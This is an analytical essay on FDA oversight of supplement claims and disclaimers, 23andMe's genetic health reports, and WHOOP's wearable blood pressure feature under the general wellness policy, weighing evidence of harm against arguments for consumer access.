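In a 2015 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Geller and colleagues estimated that injuries from supplements led to about 23,000 emergency visits a year, of which about 2,150 resulted in a hospital stay. They based the estimate on 3,667 cases from 2004 to 2013 at 63 emergency departments chosen to represent the country.

About a fifth of the visits involved children who had taken supplements unsupervised. Among people aged 65 and over, more than a third of visits were for choking or trouble swallowing pills. Better packaging and smaller tablets would prevent more of those cases than any rule on claims. But weight-loss and energy products accounted for 72% of the visits for palpitations, chest pain or a racing heart, and most of those patients were aged 20 to 34.

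These figures partly support the industry. The Council for Responsible Nutrition's *CRN Responds to Dietary Supplement Reports from Health and Human Services* put the number of American users at more than 150 million, which would mean roughly one emergency visit a year for every 6,500 users. Most supplements are probably low-risk, and premarket review of every vitamin tablet would raise prices and drive out products whose makers couldn't recover the cost of a trial. Few companies would pay to test an ingredient that any competitor could then sell.

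Many customers also want to make the choice themselves. When the FDA was considering what to do about ephedra, it received more than 13,000 comments that opposed a ban and described further restrictions as an infringement of personal choice. Hundreds of commenters suspected that drug companies would profit if ephedra became a prescription drug. Congress had passed the 1994 Act believing that supplements might help prevent disease and reduce health care spending.

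But emergency records capture only part of the harm. An injury is counted only if a doctor suspects the supplement and writes it down, which is less likely when the injury develops slowly. Geller and colleagues' method also could not detect people who got worse because they took a supplement instead of an effective medicine, which was the FDA's main worry about cholesterol claims.

### Whether the disclaimer works

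The disclaimer can protect people only if they notice it, understand it and let it affect their decisions. The available research is discouraging, though it is better on the first two steps than on the last.

*What Makes Consumers Think Dietary Supplements Are Safe and Effective?* (Dodge and Kaufman, 2007) tested the disclaimer experimentally and found that it had little effect on how safe or effective people thought a product was. *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues* (Kesselheim and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2015) reviewed the research and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

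Some evidence supports keeping some form of disclaimer. The HHS Office of Inspector General cited a 2008 review by Hooker and Teratanavat as finding that, without disclaimers, consumers can assume the FDA has reviewed or approved a product. But that review dealt with qualified health claims, whose disclaimers are worded differently and usually describe the strength of the evidence.

Participants in label experiments probably read the label more carefully than they would in a shop, because researchers show it to them and ask for their opinion. That would tend to make the disclaimer look more effective than it is. But these experiments record ratings, not purchases, and a disclaimer that leaves the average rating unchanged might still stop a few people with a serious illness from relying on the product. To find out, an experiment would need to track what people bought and whether they kept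 taking their medicines.

The disclaimer's wording may be part of the problem. A shopper who reads "supports joint health" and then reads that the product is not intended to treat any disease has to decide which statement to believe. The seller chose the first and printed it in large type on the front. The second looks like a legal formality, and in a sense it is, because the seller has to print the same two sentences however strong or weak its evidence is.

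### The dispute over the asterisk

Since about 2024, the argument in court has been over where the disclaimer goes. FDA regulations require it on every panel that carries a claim, but most manufacturers print it once, on the side or back, and put an asterisk next to the claim on the front. Consumers began filing class actions against companies that had not repeated it on each panel with a claim.

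Trade groups wanted the FDA to intervene. On November 24, 2025, the head of the Natural Products Association wrote to the agency that a public statement would "signal to the judiciary" that it should pause these cases, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA considers rulemaking and enforcement discretion on DSHEA disclaimer* (2025). The FDA announced enforcement discretion seventeen days later. The agency still requires a disclaimer on the label and a link to it from every claim.

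That did not settle the lawsuits, because private parties can still rely on a rule that an agency chooses not to enforce. In May 2026, the Council for Responsible Nutrition (2026) therefore petitioned the FDA to confirm that any change to the rule would apply retroactively and block private suits. The Council also argued that the usual layout had always been legal because an asterisk makes the disclaimer "appear" on the front. That argument is hard to reconcile with the FDA's letter, which described repeating the disclaimer on each panel as a requirement. When the agency issued the regulation in 1997, it said it wanted the disclaimer in the "same field of vision".

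The petition's better argument comes from recent case law. In *Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark* (2024), a case about baby wipes, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that an asterisk alone puts a consumer on notice that a claim has qualifications. Federal judges have applied similar reasoning to supplements. These courts were deciding what a reasonable consumer ought to do on seeing an asterisk, so their rulings aren't evidence that shoppers actually turn the bottle around.

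### Reform up to 2026

The FDA still has no complete list of the supplements it regulates. It estimates that the market has grown from 4,000 supplements in 1994 to more than 100,000 (Nutritional Outlook, 2026). In 2022 and 2024, Senator Dick Durbin introduced bills to require a list, but both failed. He introduced another in January 2026, and Representative Maxine Dexter introduced a House version in April. The House bill would require the company named on the label to list every supplement it sells in the United States (Epstein Becker Green, *Is Your Product Ready to Be Listed*). The FDA would then at least know what was on sale and whom to contact, though it couldn't judge whether a claim was true from whether the product was listed.

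The industry is divided over listing. The Council for Responsible Nutrition and consumer groups support the Senate bill, although the Council had declined to endorse an earlier version. According to Nutritional Outlook, the American Herbal Products Association accepts listing in principle but could not support the House bill's terms. The Natural Products Association opposes listing, arguing that it would take money away from research and quality without stopping dishonest sellers.

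The scale of the harm is also disputed. Supporters of the listing bill cite an FDA estimate of more than 50,000 adverse events a year, far above the roughly 2,000 reported in 2023. The head of the Natural Products Association told NutraIngredients that the larger figure had "been debunked for 20-30 years now" (*Dietary Supplement Listing Bill introduced in the House*, 2026). Geller and colleagues' estimate falls between the two, but it covers only emergency visits, so it can't settle the dispute.

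Other proposals would loosen the rules or make them more uniform. A House bill from early 2026 would stop states from adding their own supplement requirements unless they obtained an exemption (National Law Review, *Legislative Push for FDA Preemptive Authority Over Dietary Supplement Regulation*, 2026).

The FDA has revised its advice on ingredients that were not on the market before the 1994 Act. These ingredients are the main exception to the rule that companies can sell supplements without going to the agency first. A company must generally notify the FDA in advance and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe. According to *NDI notifications* (Daniells, 2026), the final guidance, issued in October 2026, takes a more flexible, case-by-case approach to that evidence and suggests 25 years as a benchmark for a history of safe use. Ephedra would not have needed such a notice, because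 companies were already selling it when the Act passed.

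## Genetic tests sold as information: 23andMe and the FDA

23andMe, a California company, began selling genetic tests to the public in November 2007. Customers mailed in a saliva sample and later logged on to a website to read what their DNA suggested about their ancestry, traits and health. Those statements were most of what they had paid for, so 23andMe could not separate its product from its claims as easily as a supplement maker, who can rewrite a label and keep selling the same capsule.

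### What 23andMe sold

A chip made by Illumina read each sample at hundreds of thousands of positions where people's DNA commonly differs. 23andMe then interpreted the customer's variants using published research that linked them to diseases or traits. The price fell from $999 at launch to $99 in 2012.

Some health reports told customers whether they carried an inherited disease they could pass on to their children. Others estimated their risk of conditions such as diabetes, or their likely response to a medicine such as warfarin, which prevents blood clots.

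The company presented all of this as information. Its general counsel, Ashley Gould, told a House subcommittee in July 2010 that "our service is for information and educational use" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing and the Consequences to the Public Health*, 2013). She said that the risk reports were predictions, not diagnoses, and that customers with questions should see a doctor or a genetic counselor. The reports typically included a disclaimer that the results were "intended for research and educational purposes only" and not "for diagnostic use", according to a *Los Angeles Times* columnist quoted by AlterNet (2013).

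The marketing made stronger claims. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) to the company, its website offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions. The site called the service a "first step in prevention" that let users "take steps toward mitigating serious diseases" such as breast cancer. James Evans, a medical geneticist who testified at the 2010 hearing, said that the industry's health claims and its small print "cannot both be true". He thought the small print was right, because most of the results had little medical significance.

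### The letters of 2010

23andMe first met the FDA in 2007, before it had any customers. Gould testified that the FDA commissioner had encouraged the company to proceed in 2008. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, said the center had never told such companies they could sell their tests without oversight. He said the companies had begun with subjects like ancestry and moved on to cancer and drug response. One company had gone from 17 reports in 2008 to more than 100.

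In May 2010, 23andMe's competitor Pathway Genomics announced that it would sell kits through Walgreens, which had more than 6,000 pharmacies. The FDA wrote to Pathway that month, and on June 10 it sent letters to 23andMe and four other firms telling them that their tests were medical devices (Bloomberg Law's *FDA Asserts Authority Over Genetic Test Products Sold Directly to Consumers* (2010)). An FDA official told *Newsweek* that the companies' claims had recently become more specific (Instrument Business Outlook's *Illumina Receives FDA Letter Regarding Research-Only Array* (2010)). One letter went to Illumina, which sold its chips for research only, but the FDA considered a chip a device when 23andMe and deCODE Genetics used it in their services.

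The House hearing followed in July. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, had bought ten tests from each of four companies, including 23andMe, and submitted DNA from five volunteers. In 68% of cases, a volunteer received different predictions for the same disease. One man's risk of prostate cancer was below average, average or above average, depending on the company. Two companies told a man who had a pacemaker to control an irregular heartbeat that his risk of the condition was below average.

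The laboratories had probably read the DNA correctly. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, had also received conflicting results for prostate cancer, and he found that the companies had tested different sets of variants. Of the sixteen variants that at least one company could have used, 23andMe had tested five, Navigenics nine and deCODE thirteen. Evans told the subcommittee that he trusted the companies to identify a letter of someone's DNA (analytical validity), but not to say what it meant for that person's risk of disease (clinical validity).

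23andMe's blog post *GAO Studies Science Non-Scientifically* (2010) called the GAO's investigation deeply flawed. The GAO's report, *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests* (2010), had already said that the investigation was not a scientific study. But 23andMe hardly disputed the central finding. A month earlier, the company had asked the FDA and the National Institutes of Health to help develop common standards, because different companies' estimates might confuse people (23andMe, 2010).

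### The warning letter

In July and September 2012, 23andMe asked the FDA to clear several of its health reports. It used the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. The FDA asked for more data. In January 2013 the company replied that it was completing some studies and planning others, which would take several months. 23andMe did not send the data, and the FDA treated both applications as withdrawn. The FDA heard nothing from the company after May, while 23andMe launched television commercials and added more reports.

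On November 22, 2013, the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing the service. By its own count, the agency had held more than 14 meetings and calls with the company and exchanged hundreds of emails. It had also suggested label changes that might have qualified some of the reports for an easier route to market. The agency said it still had no assurance that the tests worked for their intended uses.

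The letter described what could happen if a result was wrong. A woman with a false positive for a harmful BRCA variant, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, might have preventive surgery she didn't need. A woman with a false negative might not learn that she was at high risk. A patient given a wrong result about their response to warfarin, a blood thinner, might change the dose and suffer a clot or a bleed. Doctors normally control that risk with regular blood tests, but a patient who got the result at home might change the dose without waiting for one. The FDA did not identify any customer who had been harmed.

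The FDA's letter quoted the website's promises about prevention and serious diseases, and the agency concluded from them that most of the listed uses were medical. The letter did not discuss the disclaimer.

On December 5, 23andMe (2013) announced that it would stop giving new customers health reports. People who had bought kits before the FDA's letter kept access to their health reports. Later buyers could get a refund or accept ancestry results and their raw data, a file of genetic readings without interpretation (The Scientist's *23andMe Steps Back*).

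The FDA accepted that people should have access to their raw data, according to *Open Window*, an article about public genome databases. Customers could upload that data to other websites for interpretation. One such service, Promethease, charged $5 for a report based on the scientific literature. *Consumer use and response to online third-party raw DNA interpretation services* reports that demand for these services grew after the letter. Some of the interpretation that the FDA had stopped 23andMe from providing therefore continued elsewhere.

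### Which reports came back

The first health report to return was a carrier test for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. The FDA authorized it in February 2015. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the evidence included two studies of the test's accuracy, a usability study with 295 people, and a study of 302 randomly recruited people to check that the test was easy to follow and understand. The last two studies examined whether customers could manage on their own, since nobody else would be there to explain the result.

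The FDA also announced it intended to exempt similar carrier tests from premarket review. In October 2015, 23andMe resumed selling health information in the United States, with carrier and wellness reports. Carrier tests were probably an easier place to start because their results give most people little reason to have surgery or change a medicine.

The FDA did not authorize 23andMe's disease risk reports until April 2017, when it allowed them for ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease, late-onset Alzheimer's disease and celiac disease. According to *Proprietary Algorithms for Polygenic Risk*, 23andMe had to tell customers, both before they bought the test and with their results, what the test could and could not show. The company also had to explain how race and ethnicity affected the results, which other factors contributed to the disease, and what follow-up was appropriate.

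The FDA also asked for likelihood ratios, which measure how much a result should change an estimate of risk. If 20% of people with a disease have a certain variant, compared with 5% of people without it, the likelihood ratio is 4. Someone whose risk was 1% before the test then has a risk of about 4% after a positive result. A customer who hears only that the risk has quadrupled may be much more alarmed than one who hears both percentages.

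The authorized wording is narrow. The report on early-onset dystonia, a movement disorder, covers a single variant and "does not describe a person's overall risk of developing dystonia", according to a summary on Innolitics's website. The ten reports did not cover breast cancer or drug response, the subjects that had worried the FDA most in 2013. The agency later authorized reports on how customers metabolize medicines, and the next day warned the public about similar tests it had not reviewed (The Gray Sheet's *FDA Comes Down Hard On 23andMe, Putting Consumer-Directed Genetic Testing On Notice* (2013)).

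The service was still described as information after the FDA had reviewed it as a device and authorized it. The 2017 summary calls it "non-diagnostic", and a later version of 23andMe's *Terms of Service* limits it to "research, informational, and educational use only".

### The case for access

Robert Green, a medical geneticist, and Nita Farahany, a law professor, made the best-known case against the FDA in *The FDA is overcautious on consumer genomics* (*Nature*, 2014). They argued that the agency was acting on speculation about harm and should leave consumer tests alone unless evidence of it appeared. They compared a genetic risk report to a bathroom scale. Rapid weight loss can be a sign of illness, but nobody regulates the scale as a diagnostic device. Green and Farahany also saw access to genetic results as part of a longer movement that had given patients informed consent and the right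 to see their medical records. They warned that treating all such information as a device could conflict with the First Amendment.

Their evidence came from surveys of people who had received results. More than 2,000 participants in a Scripps study showed no measurable change in anxiety. In a series of randomized trials with more than 700 volunteers, about 40% learned they had a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease, and the news caused only modest, temporary distress. Two customer surveys, each of more than 1,000 people, found that fewer than 1% had changed a prescription medicine without first consulting a doctor.

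23andMe had also interviewed 32 customers with dangerous BRCA variants, 25 of whom had first learned of them from the test. Of those 25, all 11 women had consulted a health professional, and 10 had repeated the test. Thirteen relatives then learned they had the same risk.

These findings are good evidence that most customers did not panic, but weaker evidence that the service was safe. As Green and Farahany acknowledged, early customers were wealthier and better educated than the general population, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Most of the 136 customers 23andMe invited to the BRCA interviews did not take part. Green disclosed that he had written educational material for the company's website without pay, and that its scientists had contact with one of his studies but no control over the data.

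More than 500,000 people had bought consumer tests by early 2014. If even 1% of them changed a prescription on their own, that would be about 5,000 people. Most might have come to no harm, but the surveys could not show how many had acted on a false result.

### The FDA's reply

Shuren told the subcommittee that the FDA supported people's access to their genetic profiles, as long as the results were accurate and understandable. The bioethicist George Annas and the physician Sherman Elias made a similar point in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In a passage quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, they said the FDA had only required companies to show "that the tests do what the company claims they do".

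This answers the main part of Green and Farahany's case. Their surveys measured how people reacted to results, whereas the FDA asked whether the results were right. A customer can respond sensibly to a wrong result and still be worse off. Shuren gave the example of an obese person who learns of a low genetic risk of diabetes and sees no reason to lose weight. A doctor would know that the weight mattered more.

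The bathroom scale comparison fails for a similar reason. Two bathroom scales should give the same reading, but customers who checked their genetic risk with a second company often got a different answer.

Green and Farahany had a stronger case against the remedy. The FDA's order stopped new customers from getting any of the health reports, including those that posed little danger. But the agency had offered a more selective route for years, and the company had not supplied the data.

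### What made the service a device

Each 23andMe report was about one particular customer, unlike a magazine article about breast cancer genes. A false result was therefore more dangerous than an error in an article, because a woman is more likely to have surgery based on her own test.

The FDA treated the health reports as devices because they linked the customer's DNA to disease, not because they were specific to one person. Shuren testified that the FDA regarded the companies' tests as devices "on the basis of the manufacturers' claims about the test results". Ancestry reports and paternity tests for court cases are just as personal, yet he said that the FDA regulated neither. The raw data file contained more detail about the customer than any health report, and it stayed on sale.

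The FDA also did not need to settle whether the companies were giving information or advice, because a product intended for diagnosing or preventing disease is a device whether or not it tells anyone what to do. Navigenics, for example, had told a doctor that a patient was likely to react badly to an HIV drug, and listed four treatment options. Its chief executive, Vance Vanier, said this was not medical advice because the company had not told the doctor which drug or dose to use, but Evans thought it plainly was advice.

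Representative Donna Christensen asked Shuren whether a company could escape oversight just by changing its claims. He did not rule that out. He said the FDA would work with the Federal Trade Commission if a company made no medical claims but engaged in fraud.

23andMe had to give up its health reports to take this way out. Toning down the advertisements would probably not have been enough, because a report on someone's risk of breast cancer is itself evidence of intended use. The company complied with the FDA's order, so no court decided whether the agency had read the device definition correctly or whether the First Amendment protected the reports.

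## Fitness wearables and the general wellness exemption

23andMe stopped selling its health reports to new customers when the FDA objected by letter. WHOOP, a Boston company that sells a screenless fitness band by subscription, received a similar letter in July 2025 about a feature that estimates blood pressure, but kept offering the feature. The FDA then revised its policy on general wellness products, which are low-risk products it does not regulate as medical devices because their sellers offer them only for healthy living. It closed the WHOOP case eleven months after the letter.

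### From treadmills to apps

In 1995 the FDA told makers of exercise equipment that it regulated only machines sold for medical purposes, such as restoring motion to joints or helping to treat obesity. A company could sell a treadmill for general conditioning without notifying the agency, but if it later made medical claims in its advertising, the FDA would regulate the treadmill as a device. The agency took a similar approach to health apps in 2013, as Newberger explained in *Low Risk “General Wellness Products” Will Not be Regulated as Medical Devices* (2015).

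The FDA's draft policy *General Wellness* (2015) gave the first formal definition of a general wellness product. It allowed companies to mention certain diseases if they claimed only that a healthy habit might help. Newberger thought some of these claims had previously been doubtful or forbidden.

The draft covered only products with a "very low risk" to users. It excluded any product that pierced the skin, used a potentially unsafe technology such as a laser, or raised questions about biocompatibility (whether a material harms the body) or new questions about usability. The final version, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2016), required only "low risk" and dropped the questions about usability and biocompatibility. The usability question might have mattered later for products such as wristbands that estimate blood pressure, which are unlikely to injure anyone directly. Most of the danger comes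 from what wearers do after reading the number.

### The two-part test

To qualify, a product must pass two tests. Its seller must intend it only for general wellness, and it must be low risk.

Most wellness claims concern weight, fitness, stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function, and do not mention disease. The FDA also lists claims to improve the flow of qi, the life energy of traditional Chinese medicine. A seller may promise to help people manage stress, but not to treat an anxiety disorder.

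A seller may also name a chronic disease if experts generally accept that healthy habits affect it. In one of the FDA's examples, the seller of a product that encourages exercise says the product "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure" when combined with other healthy habits. The seller must use this cautious wording or say that the habit "may help living well with" the disease. A supplement maker could not make a similar claim about high blood pressure without going to the FDA first.

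A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology that may be unsafe without specific controls. A device that stimulates the nervous system with electricity to improve memory therefore does not qualify for the exemption, even though the exemption allows claims about mental acuity. The FDA also advises companies to consider whether the agency already regulates products of the same type.

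If a product passes both tests, the FDA does not intend to examine whether it is a device. The seller avoids premarket review and the rules on registration, labeling, manufacturing and reporting injuries, so it has fewer duties than a supplement maker. The agency cautions that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

### What Congress excluded in 2016

At first the policy rested entirely on the FDA's reading of the law and on enforcement discretion, which the agency can withdraw. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on December 13, 2016, gave some software firmer protection. Section 520(o)(1)(B) of the food and drug statute now excludes a software function from the definition of a device if its seller intends it "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is "unrelated" to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating any disease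 or condition.

The FDA set out its interpretation in *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019). Congress had excluded software but not hardware, so a physical sensor could still be a device. The exclusion also applies to each function separately. An Apple Watch, for example, combines unregulated wellness functions with regulated ones that detect sleep apnea and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* (2025).

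Software that helps people track their sleep is outside the device definition if its seller mentions no disease. If the seller adds that good sleep may reduce the risk of diabetes, the software is no longer clearly "unrelated" to disease, and the seller has to rely on the FDA's enforcement discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) draws the same distinction. Congress also allowed the FDA to regulate an excluded function again if the agency finds the function reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and follows certain procedures.

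The FDA updated its general policy the same day it published this interpretation. The updated policy, *General Wellness* (2019), added the statutory exclusion and kept the two-part test.

### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP introduced Blood Pressure Insights in May 2025. To use the feature, the wearer must first enter a reading from a blood pressure cuff. The band then shines light into the skin and measures changes in blood flow while the wearer sleeps, a method called photoplethysmography. An algorithm combines the shape of the pulse wave with heart rate, demographic details and other data. Each morning the app shows an estimated range for the pressure when the heart beats (systolic) and when it rests between beats (diastolic).

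In its launch article, WHOOP said that the feature "is not a medical device and cannot diagnose or manage medical conditions". The company added in a footnote that it did not intend the feature for people who were pregnant or taking blood pressure medication.

Elsewhere the company used more medical language. Its website listed the feature among its "medical-grade health & performance insights". The new band was called WHOOP MG, short for "medical grade", according to Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The feature came only with the most expensive membership, which also included an FDA-cleared electrocardiogram function.

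In a 2021 warning letter, the FDA rejected Owlet's argument that its "smart sock", which measured babies' pulse and blood oxygen, was a wellness product. Owlet did not say that the sock diagnosed disease, but it promised to notify parents if a reading left the "safe" zone. The FDA concluded that Owlet intended the sock to identify low oxygen and a slow heart rate. The FDA later authorized several of Owlet's socks.

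### The warning letter

FDA officials discussed the feature with WHOOP on May 15 and May 27, 2025. On June 2 the company wrote that it considered the feature outside the device definition because it did not intend the feature for diagnosis or treatment, and because section 520(o)(1)(B) excluded it as healthy-lifestyle software.

The FDA rejected both arguments in its warning letter of July 14. It reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension" (low and high blood pressure). Because WHOOP intended to give users such an estimate, the agency concluded that it intended the feature for diagnosis, even though the company had said the opposite.

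The FDA pointed out that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even when their labels did not mention diagnosing hypertension. It saw no important difference between showing a daily range, as WHOOP did, and showing a live reading.

The FDA also relied on WHOOP's statement that "Higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep" and on the app's display of the result on a green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range. It quoted the "medical-grade" wording only when describing the website, not in its main argument.

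The FDA said in its letter that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the product's design. It also said that some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension, but did not say how many.

One of the FDA's reasons for denying the software exclusion was strained. The agency argued that because the feature implied that blood pressure could cause wellness results such as poor sleep, WHOOP did not intend it to encourage a healthy lifestyle. But many wellness products imply that something measurable affects how people feel. The FDA's other reason was stronger. If blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosis, the feature is not "unrelated" to diagnosis, as the statute requires it to be.

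The FDA added that the feature would fail the low-risk test even if WHOOP intended it only for wellness. Suppose a man's systolic pressure is really 150, but his band shows 120. His doctor measures 150, and they blame the difference on white coat hypertension, a rise in blood pressure caused by nerves at the clinic. He goes without treatment, and because high blood pressure often has no symptoms, he may not discover the mistake until he has a stroke or heart attack.

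### WHOOP refuses

The FDA gave WHOOP fifteen business days to reply and warned that it could seize products or seek an injunction or financial penalties. The company had already told officials it would keep marketing the feature. WHOOP publicly disagreed with the FDA, comparing the feature to its measurements of breathing rate and heart rate variability. In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, the company said its members "should be able to access data about their bodies". In August it confirmed it would not disable the feature.

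WHOOP had some reason to expect political support. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, told a House subcommittee that he wanted every American to use a wearable. Orrick's *Will FDA’s Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025) noted that any action against WHOOP would appear to conflict with that aim.

In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow (2026), a medical technology consultant, criticized WHOOP for appealing to Kennedy instead of working with the FDA, and for leaving its marketing unchanged when the talks began. Karow thought WHOOP might have settled the matter sooner if it had offered in May to remove the words "medical-grade."

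### Whether a measurement can be inherently medical

The strongest criticism of the FDA's theory is that it would cover most of what wearables measure. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) pointed to heart rate and blood oxygen. An abnormal value of either can be a sign of disease, yet companies had for years sold wellness devices that measure them. The FDA had created product codes for oximeters intended for sport, aviation and general wellness, but it required clearance for the same oximeter if its maker intended it for hospital use.

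Gonzalez and colleagues argued that the FDA had always decided such cases by the seller's claims. In its wellness policy, the agency accepted an app that recorded heart workouts because the seller made no disease claim, even though the recordings might be inaccurate. Gonzalez and colleagues also rejected the separate argument about risk, since a wrong heart rate or oxygen reading could have serious consequences too.

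Karow made the same objection using the example of a bathroom scale, since weight is inherently associated with obesity. Green and Farahany had used the same example to defend genetic tests. Karow argued that the exclusion Congress created in 2016 would become meaningless if every number that could help with a diagnosis made a product a device.

Supporters of the FDA's position can reply that people act on a blood pressure reading no matter what the label says. Doctors diagnose hypertension largely from the number, whereas a fast pulse has many possible causes and is often just the result of exertion, such as climbing stairs. WHOOP weakened its case by writing that the ways blood pressure affects performance, sleep and recovery were "not well understood or widely studied". If the wellness uses were uncertain, the best-established reason for wanting the number was medical. The FDA made a similar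 argument in 1996, when it inferred the intended use of cigarettes from the known effects of nicotine.

This reply does not fully answer the point about the scale, because doctors also use weight to diagnose obesity. The two products differ mainly in risk. An ordinary scale is reasonably accurate, and most people can see whether they are gaining a lot of weight, but they usually cannot feel their blood pressure rising. The FDA's case was therefore stronger on the low-risk test than on the definition of a device, but its main argument was about the definition.

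The evidence about the gauge was similarly mixed. Karow observed that other fitness products use traffic-light colors for heart rate zones and activity. She also thought the FDA had misread "higher" blood pressure, which could mean higher than the wearer's usual level. Her reading would have been more convincing if the app had compared wearers only with their own past readings, but the FDA said the gauge's colors marked a target range.

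Karow also questioned the FDA's reliance on misuse. She asked what harm there was in people with hypertension getting an idea of their blood pressure, since they would probably see a doctor if they noticed warning signs. Her point is fair for high readings, whether or not they are accurate. But the FDA was worried mainly about falsely low readings, which give no warning sign.

### The revision of January 2026

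On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the 2019 policy. It kept the two-part test and explained how the test applies to wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose and similar measurements without piercing the skin. As well as passing both parts, such a product must meet four conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service:

- The seller must not intend it to diagnose, prevent or treat a disease.
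- The seller must not intend it as a substitute for a device that the FDA has authorized, cleared or approved.
- Its claims, functions and readings must not prompt or guide a specific clinical action. An app that told users to change their dose of a medicine would presumably fail.
- It must not show values that mimic the ones doctors use, unless those values are validated.

The FDA illustrated the new policy with a wrist-worn device very like WHOOP's. The device assesses activity and recovery, and reports sleep using a motion sensor and pulse rate and blood pressure using light. It qualifies as a general wellness product as long as its blood pressure values are validated and none of the seller's claims about its functions imply a medical or clinical use.

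Another example is a wearable that uses tiny needles to estimate blood glucose. The seller offers it to people who want to understand how their bodies respond to certain foods, and warns people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it. The FDA accepts this as a wellness claim if the values are validated. The product still does not qualify for the exemption because its needles penetrate the outer layer of the skin, and the seller cannot change that by rewriting the label.

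A sensor that estimated glucose with light could qualify for the exemption. As recently as February 2024, the FDA warned the public against smartwatches and rings marketed as measuring glucose without piercing the skin, because it had not authorized any. For a person with diabetes, a wrong glucose reading could easily be more dangerous than a microneedle. But the policy automatically excludes products with microneedles, while it relies on validation and limits on claims to address wrong readings.

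The third new example is a wearable for elite athletes that monitors electrolyte balance, lactate and hemoglobin. Its label limits it to exercise and disclaims any diagnostic use. It qualifies for the exemption if its values are validated. Doctors routinely use hemoglobin levels to diagnose disease, so the FDA was now willing to accept a wellness purpose for such measurements.

Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* described the revisions as more flexible in places but not a wholesale change. They included separate guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) predicted that the new wellness policy might help innovation but would be difficult to apply in places.

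The FDA substantially changed its position on blood pressure. In July 2025 it wrote that estimating blood pressure was "not a low-risk function", partly because it actively regulated other products that did so. In January 2026 it stated that the technology in the wristband example posed no safety risk that required specific controls. But it still advised companies to consider whether it regulated products of the same type. Applied strictly, that advice would count against the wristband the FDA had just accepted.

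The FDA's examples also leave "validated" vague, giving neither an acceptable margin of error nor a standard test. A qualifying product does not go through premarket review, so the seller would not have to submit its validation study before selling it.

Karow expected WHOOP's lobbying to fail and later wrote that she had been wrong. The timing is suggestive but does not show that the lobbying caused the change. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, openly favored lighter regulation. On the day of the revision, he told Fox Business that companies "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation.

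### What WHOOP changed

The FDA closed the case on June 17, 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) referred to WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labeling, and to the updated policy. The agency said it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified", but it did not list the modifications.

A WHOOP spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company's changes included adjusting the boundaries on the dial so that users would not think the feature was classifying their blood pressure clinically. Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop* quoted the company as calling its changes "purely visual".

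According to Karow, WHOOP had also removed the terms "medical grade" and "clinical grade" from its descriptions of the feature by January, but had otherwise left the interface and marketing much the same. The removal was not immediate, since *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery*, an undated WHOOP article, mentions the FDA's objection but still lists the feature among "medical-grade" insights.

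In *Blood Pressure Insights*, a later article on WHOOP's Australian site, the company describes the feature as "intended for general wellness purposes only" and asks users to enter three cuff readings, up from one in the launch article. The extra readings could improve the estimates, but WHOOP has not presented the change as a response to the FDA, and the American version may differ.

WHOOP reported changing how the feature looked and how the company described it, but did not say that it had changed how it estimates blood pressure. If the estimates stayed the same, so did the danger of a falsely low reading, the FDA's main stated reason for treating the feature as risky. A different dial might make some users less likely to treat the result as a diagnosis, but they would still see a number they could compare with their doctor's.

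In its closing letter, the FDA said only that it would not enforce the device rules against this version of the feature. It did not withdraw its theory that the feature is a device. Another company could cite the wristband example in the new policy, but no court decided whether section 520(o)(1)(B) covers blood pressure readings.

WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, wrote that many experts had told the company that removing the feature was "the only path forward" (SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*). WHOOP refused, and was still able to raise $575 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $10.1 billion. But it was lucky that the FDA changed its policy before taking the dispute further. A company that followed WHOOP's example under a stricter commissioner could lose its product.

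WHOOP still includes the blood pressure feature in the same membership as its medical functions. In August 2026 that membership cost $359 a year, and customers could pay for it from tax-advantaged health accounts, according to *Why would you pay $359 for the most expensive Whoop membership?* (Washenko, 2026). Karow had called this bundling the most damaging evidence against the company, because it let WHOOP borrow the credibility of its cleared features while denying that this one was medical. The new policy excludes a product if claims about any of its functions imply a medical use. Read literally, that might exclude the whole band, but the FDA evidently judged the blood pressure feature separately, as it does when it applies the software exclusion.

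### How accurate the readings are

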